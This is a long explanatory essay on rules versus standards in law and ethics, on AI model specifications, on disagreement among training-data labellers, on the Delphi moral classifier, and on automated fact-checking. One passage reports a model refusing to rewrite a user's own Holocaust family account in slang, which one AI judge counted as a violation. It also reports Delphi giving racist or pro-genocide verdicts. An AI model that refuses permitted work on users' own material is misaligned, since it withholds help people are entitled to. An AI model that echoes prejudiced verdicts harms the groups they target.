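Somebody has to decide the doubtful cases, but lawmakers can choose when. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A ban on driving over 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Under the rule, the legislature works out how fast is too fast before anyone drives, whereas under the standard a court does so afterwards, for one driver on one road.

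Kaplow's main point was that rules take more work to write and less to use. If a rule takes 100 hours to draft and one hour per case to apply, while a standard takes 10 hours to draft and four hours per case, the rule saves time once there are more than 30 cases. Drivers can also look up a speed limit, but under a standard they have to guess what speed a court will find excessive. This favours rules for common conduct, such as speeding, and standards for conduct that is rare or varies a lot.

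In reply to the common complaint that rules are crude, Kaplow argued that whether a law is a rule and whether it is crude are separate questions. Lawmakers can make a rule as detailed as they like, with different speed limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries, and a court can apply a standard crudely. But lawmakers can't write a rule to fit facts that nobody knows yet.

The analysis assumes that everyone agrees what the law is for, such as preventing accidents without wasting drivers' time. It is less useful when people disagree about the aim.

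### Can anyone write morality down?

The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that people could write down part of morality. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he listed several basic duties: to keep promises, repair the wrongs one has done, show gratitude, distribute good things justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid doing harm. He treated truthfulness as part of keeping promises, because a person who speaks implicitly undertakes not to lie. He called these duties prima facie because each always counts but a weightier one can override it. He gave no general ranking of them, and for the final verdict on an act he quoted Aristotle: "The decision rests with perception."

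Jonathan Dancy denies that the items on such a list always count. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defended particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. If I have borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back. But if I find out that you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger one. Evidence works in the same way. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red, but not if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red.

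John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979) similarly argues that however thoughtfully someone tried to reduce a kind person's outlook to rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong. McDowell thinks people find this hard to accept because they assume that anyone who judges consistently must be following a formula. He uses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add two to argue that a formula doesn't explain even how people go on adding two.

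Defenders of principles reply that the stolen book shows only that the principle was badly stated, and that the duty is to return things to people who were entitled to lend them. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argued that principles can include the conditions under which a feature counts. Dancy answers that there is no reason to expect the list of conditions to end. Brad Hooker's worry is practical: it would be hard to trust someone who thinks that having made a promise might count for nothing.

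Suppose a doctor tells a widower that his wife did not suffer, when she did. For Ross, the lie counts against her act and the man's relief counts in its favour. If the relief matters more, she acted rightly, though she still has something to regret. A particularist would first ask whether the falsehood counts against her at all. It wouldn't if she were bluffing at cards, and it may not here if the widower was asking for comfort rather than information. McDowell would say that a doctor with the right sensitivity would see what to do, and that nobody could turn what she sees into instructions.

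None of these philosophers offers a procedure for reaching a verdict. Two followers of Ross could accept every duty on his list and still disagree about the doctor, and two particularists could disagree about the doctor too. Ross is still more useful to someone building a discriminator, because they can use his list to decide what to look for. Dancy and McDowell can only recommend asking a good judge, and people who disagree about the doctor will often also disagree about who is a good judge.

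### Specifications for AI behaviour

AI companies now face the same difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their language models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. Both mix strict prohibitions with broad principles. Other language models often judge whether a response complies with these documents, so it matters whether those models interpret the text in the same way.

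Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases that such documents don't settle. They paired values at random from the 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios and gave them to twelve models from four companies. In more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially in which value they favoured.

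They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole Model Spec and asked them to judge 5,000 responses written by OpenAI's models. Claude and o3 agreed 67.5% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini 76.8%, an average of about 72%.

The judges agreed 72% of the time, but judges who guessed would also agree quite often. On average the judges flagged about 40% of the responses as a problem. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would both flag 16% of responses and both pass 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement possible beyond chance. Here that is (72 − 52)/(100 − 52), or about 0.42. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

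The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the text. For example, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the responding model supplied one. o3 rated this compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude judged that leaving out well-established science broke the principle of factual accuracy. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal, while Claude judged that users were entitled to transform their own material.

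Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote hard cases, so the judges would probably agree more on everyday requests. The figures also measure only consistency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) points out that the Model Spec has no ground truth, so nobody can count how often each judge was right.

Sometimes two rules in the text conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the Model Spec for such conflicts. They split it into 405 rules, grouped the related ones, and had Claude Opus 5 look for conflicting pairs. For each pair, the model had to describe a specific situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing elsewhere in the document resolves the conflict. It found 13 candidates, and two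 human reviewers confirmed five.

In one of the five cases, a developer's software needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". Under one rule, the model should translate without comment when a program will read the output, and under another it should point out false premises. In another case, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. The model should help with fiction without imposing a point of view, but should also state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

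Five is a small number, given that 405 rules form more than 80,000 pairs. When the researchers dropped the requirement to give a detailed argument, the same model reported 221 contradictions, of which only three held up. Most of the others turned out not to be contradictions once the reviewers considered exceptions and examples in the surrounding text. The search may have missed some contradictions, because it covered only rules with the same level of authority and used only one model. But on this evidence, unclear words cause far more disagreement than outright contradictions do.

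Companies can revise their written rules as problems appear. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes having models from several companies apply a written constitution to real conversations, tracing each disagreement to a passage, and drafting a clearer version for a person to review. Courts build up case law in much the same way, and the limitation is the same: a ruling makes future verdicts consistent without showing that it was correct.

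Ranking the values in advance may not change much. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave language models their own stated ranking of 16 values before asking them to choose between actions in dilemmas. This rarely brought the models' choices into line with the ranking, and for many models the match got worse.

### When simple formulas beat experts

Rules have a much better record when somebody can check the results. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by a formula that combined a few facts in a fixed way. The predictions were about such things as success in training or whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one of the studies, the formula did as well as the experts or better.

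Robyn Dawes showed that the formula could be very crude. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compared human judges with formulas on several sets of data. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used personality test scores to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. In another, graduate students in Illinois predicted other students' grades from ten pieces of information. In the last, an admissions committee in Oregon rated applicants, and Dawes compared its ratings with the faculty's ratings of the same students years later. The figures below are correlations with the outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction.

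| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

"Equal weights" means putting every measure on the same scale and adding them up. For the Oregon applicants, the equally weighted sum of a test score, undergraduate grades and a rating of the applicant's college predicted the faculty's later opinion much better than the committee did. Equal weights sometimes even beat weights fitted to past data, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample. A formula that only imitated a judge's verdicts also tended to predict better than the judge.

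Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which facts matter and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them. A formula also gives the same answer to the same case every time, while a tired committee may not.

The largest comparison of formulas with human judgment, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly better than people in 63 studies, about equal in 65, and clearly worse in eight. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, which is a modest advantage, but they also cost much less than clinicians.

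Meehl knew that formulas have a weakness like the one Hart had found in laws. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema nearly every Tuesday. If he has just broken his leg, anyone can tell that he will stay at home tonight, but the formula doesn't account for broken legs. In principle, an expert could override the formula in such cases. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust warned in 1989 that clinicians tend to find too many exceptions, and do worse by overriding the formula than they would by always following it.

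Researchers could discover this only because they had outcomes to compare with the predictions. A prisoner either broke parole or didn't, regardless of what the parole board and the formula had predicted. From the outcomes, researchers could learn which facts were useful, whether each counted for or against the prisoner, and whether the board or the formula had predicted better. Some of Dawes's outcomes were less independent. Later faculty ratings are also opinions, so a formula that predicts them well might only be predicting the faculty's prejudices.

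What happens to the widower will not settle whether the doctor was wrong to lie. He may find out and be grateful, but someone who puts honesty first will still think the lie was wrong. Without an outcome that settles the question, there is nothing to fit the weights to.

Equal weights don't make the formula work here. They worked for Dawes partly because his measures mostly agreed. Students with high test scores tend to have good grades, so almost any sensible weights put the applicants in roughly the same order. In the doctor's case the considerations conflict. If the lie scores minus one and the relief plus one, equal weights give zero. The verdict then depends on whether honesty or mercy gets slightly more weight, which is what people are arguing about.

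Polymarket's disputes do have an apparent outcome, UMA's final vote. Wen and colleagues found that a language model with web search, using only information from before the decision, matched that vote in 232 of 259 disputed questions (89.6%). The model is therefore useful for predicting the vote, but a bettor who believes the voters misread the rules about Zelenskyy's suit would expect it to make the same mistake.

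## What a training label records

The formulas that beat clinicians and admissions committees were fitted to outcomes. Where no outcome exists, engineers usually collect labels from paid workers, moderators or experts, and train a classifier to predict the verdicts those people would give.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Suppose a newspaper wants a program that flags toxic comments under its articles. Its engineers collect 50,000 old comments, pay people to mark each one "toxic" or "not toxic", and set aside 10,000 of the labelled comments.

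The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the text of a comment and returns a score p between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss measures how badly the score fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log p when the label is "toxic" and −log(1 − p) when it is "not toxic". If the label is "toxic", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

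Fitting means changing the weights to reduce the average loss. The computer takes a few comments, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss on them, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The engineers then run the classifier on the 10,000 comments they put aside and count how often its verdicts match the labels. This held-out test shows whether the classifier has only memorised its examples.

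This procedure does not test whether a comment really is toxic. If all the labellers mistook sarcasm for abuse, a classifier that made the same mistake would get a perfect score.

### Sixty labellers out of a hundred

Imagine that 100 people label a single comment, a joke about a minister's weight, and 60 of them call it toxic. If the engineers train on all 100 labels, the average loss on this comment is

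−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p).

Suppose 60% of labellers call a comment toxic and 40% do not. Under cross-entropy loss, a score of 0.99 gives an average loss of 1.85, a score of 0.9 gives 0.98, and a score of 0.6 gives 0.67. The loss is smallest at the score p where its slope is zero, which means 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so p = 0.6. The same calculation works for any other split, so with enough data the classifier's score approaches the probability that a randomly chosen labeller would call the comment toxic.

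A classifier's score may be quite different from the probability that a comment is toxic. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers call a joke toxic, and there is a fact about whether it is. If the joke is toxic, 40 labellers were wrong, and if it isn't, 60 were. The classifier returns 0.6 in both cases.

If the labellers were always right, they would all agree about the joke. A score of 0.6 could then arise only because the classifier can't distinguish some toxic comments from harmless ones. For example, "nice one, genius" might appear under 100 articles, 60 times as a sneer and 40 times as a compliment, and the classifier's input is only the words. In this case, 0.6 is the probability that such a comment is toxic, given its words. But nobody can tell from the score alone whether it reflects this ambiguity or disagreement among labellers.

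Before training, engineers often keep only the majority label. The joke then goes into the training set as "toxic" with an ideal score of 1, and the 40 dissenters' labels disappear from both the training and test data.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that a classifier trained on people's labels can, at best, give the results of a poll of those people at the time they labelled the data. They were writing about moral verdicts, but the mathematics is the same for labels such as "this article is misinformation".

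### Careless clicks and settled opinions

Some of the 40 dissenters may have clicked the wrong button. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on labelling and interviewed ten people who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble, which are error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the labeller. The instructions for labelling the joke might not specify whether mockery counts as toxic, or the text might not show whether the writer was a friend of the minister. Clearer instructions would help with the first problem, but not with the second or with disagreement about how much cruelty a joke may contain.

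People also disagree on questions that look factual. In language inference, people judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies that he has an audience. According to *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreements on this task are stable and that each person's judgments are coherent.

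*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a way to separate slips from settled opinions. Its main data came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that had collected toxicity ratings for 1.8 million online comments, with four to ten raters for each comment. Some raters had seen the same comment more than once, and if a rater gave two different answers, at least one must have been a slip. On comments that about 60% of raters had called toxic, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If s is the chance of a slip, two answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s), so s is about 0.18.

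We can apply the same slip rate to the joke. Suppose 65 of the 100 labellers have the settled opinion that it is toxic, and 35 that it isn't. About 11 of the 65 will slip and click "not toxic", and about 6 of the 35 will slip the other way, which gives the observed split of 60 to 40. So carelessness explains a little of the disagreement, but most of it is real.

Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against individual raters' settled opinions instead of the majority label. A popular type of toxicity classifier had an AUROC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual opinions. They also scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority verdict. It is perfect by definition against majority labels, but its score against individual opinions was much lower on some tasks than on others.

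| Task | Measure | Score against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this comment toxic? | AUROC | 0.734 |
| Is this article credible? | Accuracy | 62.6% |
| How adult is this web page? | Accuracy | 79.5% |
| What object is in this small photograph? | Accuracy | 91.1% |
| Which meaning of the word does this sentence use? | Accuracy | 99.7% |

The exact figures are uncertain, because a second way of estimating slips gave 0.806 for toxic comments and the credibility result is based on only 50 articles. But the contrast between contested and uncontested tasks is too large for this uncertainty to explain. The adjusted score measures how many people would agree with a verdict, not how often the verdict is right. If the 60 who called the joke toxic were correct, a classifier that labeled it toxic would lose marks for a correct answer.

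Experience doesn't remove the disagreement either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which pairs of moderators from a popular Reddit forum had a kappa of only 0.46. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports the same kappa for the labels in HateXplain, a hate speech dataset.

One response is to choose openly whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* describes a classifier that models each labeller separately and then predicts the verdict of a chosen jury. For online toxicity, the jury might include more women and Black people, who are common targets of harassment. Users can then see whose standard the classifier applies, though somebody still has to pick the jury and may need to defend the choice.

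### A consensus that most labellers didn't share

In 2020 a team from Google, Stanford and Amazon published GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had tagged using 28 categories of emotion. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski reports how five people tagged it. One chose excitement and joy, another approval and relief, and a third approval and desire. The fourth chose admiration and the fifth gratitude. The team kept any tag that at least two people had chosen, so the official label was "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

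Kucharski went back to the raw data and scored each labeller against the official tags using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false positives and false negatives. The team's own language model had scored 0.46, higher than 87% of the people whose judgements had produced the tags.

The model was better than most people at predicting what the two-vote rule would produce, which is a narrower skill than reading emotions. It did badly on other emotion datasets until the team trained it further on labels from those datasets. The person who had been waiting since September probably knew the right answer, but the labels don't include that person's opinion.

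In some cases the rule for combining opinions does define the correct answer. Kucharski's example is LIBOR, an interest rate defined as an average of estimates submitted by banks, so a model that predicted the average correctly was right about LIBOR. For cases like the emotion tags, Kucharski suggests predicting either the verdicts of one named expert or the whole spread of human answers instead.

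### Describing a dog and judging its owner

Labels also depend on what the labellers think they are doing. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or texts, with 20 factual labels and 20 normative labels for every item.

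Some participants were told of no rule and answered only factual questions, such as whether the dog in a photograph was large. The researchers recorded a violation if a participant found any of the three banned features, and called the resulting labels descriptive. Other participants read the rule and said whether the item broke it, which produced normative labels.

The factual questions produced more violations than the other method, even though the two should give the same results, since a dog breaks the rule exactly when it has a banned feature. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two kinds of label differed significantly for 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify.

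People reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often under the factual questions, so the gap probably isn't just the result of three factual questions giving people three chances to say yes. Telling participants the purpose of the questions, such as finding out whether meals were healthy and wholesome, didn't remove the gap. The researchers suspect that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge. A tenant might lose their pet if a medium-sized dog is called large, whereas the same description does no harm in a survey.

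Balagopalan and colleagues tested how well classifiers predicted whether people would find a violation. Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms than those trained on people's judgments of violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

The effect was weakest for the forum comments, which are the closest of the four to real moderation. Only 3.5% received significantly different labels. The participants were also online workers applying made-up rules, and a landlord with a real building might be stricter. Still, the same people may answer "is this claim false?" and "does this post break our rule against false claims?" differently. A website that deletes posts based on answers to the first question may delete more than its own moderators would.

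### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions of situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version of that work. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

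The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements. About 1.5 million come from a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday life, and the rest come from short stories with a moral and an immoral ending, clear-cut ethical scenarios, and ratings of offensive social media posts. Talat and colleagues point out that much of the material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

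The researchers produced many of the 1.7 million entries by rewriting others, so they collected fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions. For instance, they turned the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, and labelled that statement as one to reject. Most of the labellers whose background is known were white Americans.

The researchers built Delphi by training an existing 11-billion-parameter language model on these judgements. They then tested it on 1,000 examples it had not seen. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. Delphi's answers passed 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. Only Delphi had been trained on this collection, so part of its lead may come from training on these particular labellers' language and values.

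The researchers also combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. It rejected only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right. The first wording can also be read as a description of how poor people live, so here too a small change to the question changes the verdict.

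Visitors to Delphi's website soon found worse answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, some were racist, sexist or in favour of genocide, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also answered that spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children was okay, but that spending $15 billion would be wasteful.

Talat and colleagues argued that better accuracy would not solve the underlying problem. They noted that the Norm Bank mixes moral verdicts with other kinds of advice. For example, Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. They also compared moral polling with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was almost exactly right. The ox had a weight that people could check, and they think treating morality the same way is a category error. In parts of Europe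 most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a classifier trained on their verdicts would probably repeat the prejudice.

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgements rather than prescribing a "moral truth", and that it isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. Talat and colleagues reply that a system that outputs "it's wrong" is making a moral judgement, whatever its makers intended. This seems right, but changing the output to "most of our labellers would call this wrong" could fix the problem. The comparison with the ox is less decisive. Someone who thinks moral questions have correct answers can agree that polls are a bad way to find them. The example of the Roma supports this view at least as well as it supports theirs, because it treats the majority as mistaken.

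Delphi is an early system, and its developers have since tried to improve it in two ways. They trained one version on extra labels for 78,131 questions from visitors to its website, which cut the share of rights it rejected from 1.3% to 0.7%. Another version combined Delphi's verdicts with ten written principles, including "do not kill". It did 3.7% better on deliberately provocative questions and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

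Later researchers have mostly studied general-purpose language models, and some have kept the whole spread of human verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, with 51,776 user judgements, and asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. When people were divided about evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the best GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average. A model's verdicts on a dilemma were often nearly all the same, usually "acceptable". Newer models may do better.

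Scoring against a single answer is still common. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compare the models' verdicts with some reference standard, and only ten assess whether a reasonable person could hold the verdict. In 2026 a group that included Google DeepMind researchers argued in *Nature* that tests should also show how and why a model responds as it does, according to UAB, one author's university.

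### What a moral label is about

Suppose 100 people read about the doctor who told a widower that his wife had not suffered, and 60 of them label the lie "wrong". A classifier trained on those labels will return 0.6. Whether 0.6 is a good answer depends on what the labels are about, and philosophers disagree about that.

Moral realists think a label is an attempt to report a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, either 60 or 40 of the labellers made a mistake, and a classifier is accurate if its verdict matches the fact. Delphi's 92.8% then measures agreement with people who may be wrong, not moral accuracy. The labels can still be evidence, as doctors' opinions are evidence about a disease, but we would need some reason to think these labellers are good judges of lies.

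Another view is that the label records the norms of a group. Eating with the left hand is rude in India and unremarkable in the United States, so a label has to specify whose norms it applies. Delphi labelled the practice normal in India, which is inaccurate on this view even if every American labeller would agree with that label. A group's norm can differ from the average of its members' private opinions. Most members of a profession might think a rule silly and still know that breaking it is unacceptable among their colleagues. To check a classifier, a researcher could ask members what their group accepts and observe what the group punishes. The 60–40 split might then mean that the group has no settled norm about merciful lies, or that the 100 people belong to two groups.

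A label might also record only the labeller's own attitude. The 60 disapprove of the lie and the 40 don't, and there is no further question about who is right. Expressivists go a little further and say that calling the lie wrong expresses disapproval, like booing, rather than making a claim that could be true or false. Either way, a classifier can accurately predict who will disapprove, and 0.6 is the correct probability that a randomly picked labeller will. This kind of accuracy is the easiest to check because the researcher can ask the same people again. The settled opinions that Gordon and colleagues estimated are the natural target for such a classifier.

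The attitude view has trouble with people who change their minds, as Kölbel's example of the man who reconsidered Matisse suggests. Suppose one of the 60 thinks about the widower for two days and then changes his label. An engineer who wants to predict attitudes should keep both labels and their dates, while one who wants the truth would want to know what the labeler noticed during those two days.

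## Automated verdicts on disputed factual claims

Disputes about facts look easier to settle than disputes about white lies, because there is usually evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to one American rumour, members of Congress voted in 2022 to give themselves a 21% pay raise. Anyone can look up their salaries, which hadn't changed since 2009. Programs can now do this kind of research, and many people already ask chatbots to.

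### From a claim to a verdict

An automated fact-checker usually works in stages. It first isolates a claim that evidence could settle, ignoring any commentary around it. It then writes search queries, such as "congressional salary 2022", retrieves web pages and summarises what they contain about the claim. If the summaries lack needed information, it searches again. Finally, a language model reads the evidence and returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted".

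Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) showed in *ClaimCheck* that even a small language model can check factual claims well if each stage of the process is simple enough. Their system matched the human verdict on 76.4% of the claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems that used much larger models. The people who labelled AVeriTeC had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.62, so some of the system's apparent mistakes may reflect doubtful labels.

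Weighing the sources is harder, because someone has to decide which pages count as evidence. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) compares several ways of doing this in RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web for news about a claim. Using only mainstream news improved macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, by 5.9%. Using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. The full system scored 0.81 on standard test sets.

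Arya and colleagues also found that going with the majority of the evidence often worked worse than setting a threshold, such as counting a claim as supported when a quarter of the evidence supports it. This may be because many articles on a subject never mention the claim.

The mainstream news filter improves the score, but it relies on a human judgement about whom to trust, so someone who thinks the mainstream press is wrong about a claim has no reason to accept the verdict.

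### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Researchers often score automated fact-checkers against the ratings of professional ones. The LIAR dataset, for example, contains claims rated by PolitiFact, an American organisation that checks politicians' statements. PolitiFact's scale runs from True through Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False and False to Pants on Fire. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives a false or misleading statement between one and four Pinocchios.

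Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether fact-checkers agree. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticized fact-checkers for rating a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and for rating predictions as accurate or inaccurate before anyone can know. They thought these practices assumed that facts are never open to interpretation. Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that fact-checkers showed a high level of consistency. In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post* and found that they agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on claims in the Half True to Mostly False range.

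Part of the difference comes from how researchers treat the middle ratings. Suppose PolitiFact rates a claim Mostly False and the *Post* gives it two Pinocchios. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, reported that Amazeen had treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so her method would count this pair as agreement. In an early draft of the other study, Lim split each scale into two halves, which put these two ratings on opposite sides, and counted such pairs as "completely opposite". Lim found 14 opposite pairs among 70 claims, but in none of them had one organisation given its best rating and the other either of its two worst.

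Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, made the largest comparison of fact-checkers' ratings. They used software to find 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, had checked between 2016 and 2022. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them. The researchers then read the other 228 and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

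| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer categories, such as Satire and Scam | 98 |
| The organisations focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation published before there was enough evidence | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

In 2014, Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact gave contradictory ratings to the claim that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought "anyone" meant immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

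One contradiction in 749 is impressive, but the figure depends on what counts as a contradiction. The 59 cases classed as differences of focus include the claim about the congressional pay raise, which Snopes rated False and PolitiFact rated Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Counting all 59 as real disagreements would raise the total to 60 out of 749, or 8%.

The choice of claims matters at least as much. PolitiFact looks for statements that contain a verifiable fact, and Lee and colleagues could compare only the 6.5% of claims that both organisations had chosen to check. Fact-checkers probably expect to be able to settle such claims. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) removed this choice in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, which Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking.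 All three chose the same category for only 49.3% of the articles, and for 8.7% each chose a different one. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

Professionals therefore agree well about whether a claim they both chose to check is basically true or false, but much less well about degrees of falsehood or about claims that somebody else picked. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same strong agreement on basic truth and weaker agreement on degree in Donald Trump's first-term statements as president. Of the 64 that PolitiFact rated True or Mostly True, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. But the *Post* gave two, three or four Pinocchios almost at random to the statements that PolitiFact rated Half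 True. For example, the *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards on environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied to Amazeen that agreement between fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with each other. Markowitz and three colleagues tried to rule this out by checking ten of Trump's statements against online sources, without looking at published fact-checks. They were unanimous about eight, three of the four agreed on the other two, and the results matched the published verdicts. Ten statements is very few, and the researchers might share the journalists' politics, but sceptics can check the same sources themselves.

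### Claims less than a day old

An automated fact-checker would be most useful in the first hours of a rumour, before any professional has published a verdict. Arya and colleagues tested one such program, RealTiCheck, under these conditions. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers checked 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the program's.

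When RealTiCheck required at least 75% of the evidence to support a claim, its precision was 0.88, so the professionals agreed with 88% of its "supported" verdicts. With a 25% threshold, its F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. How good that is depends on the share of claims the professionals found to be supported. If it was 70%, a program that always answered "supported" would score 0.82. RealTiCheck scored 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous, which suggests that it did worse on the ones that divided them.

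The professional fact-checkers also had only the evidence available that day. On April 9, 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False. A program that matched Snopes's rating on the first day would have given a sensible answer that was soon out of date.

Chatbots have had more trouble with new claims. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok also misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv during an Iranian missile attack.

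Full Fact asked the chatbots the same questions again after its articles appeared. Every chatbot that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now got it right. But two Gemini models still gave wrong answers about AI-generated pictures of the Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission. Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but said he wasn't the mayor.

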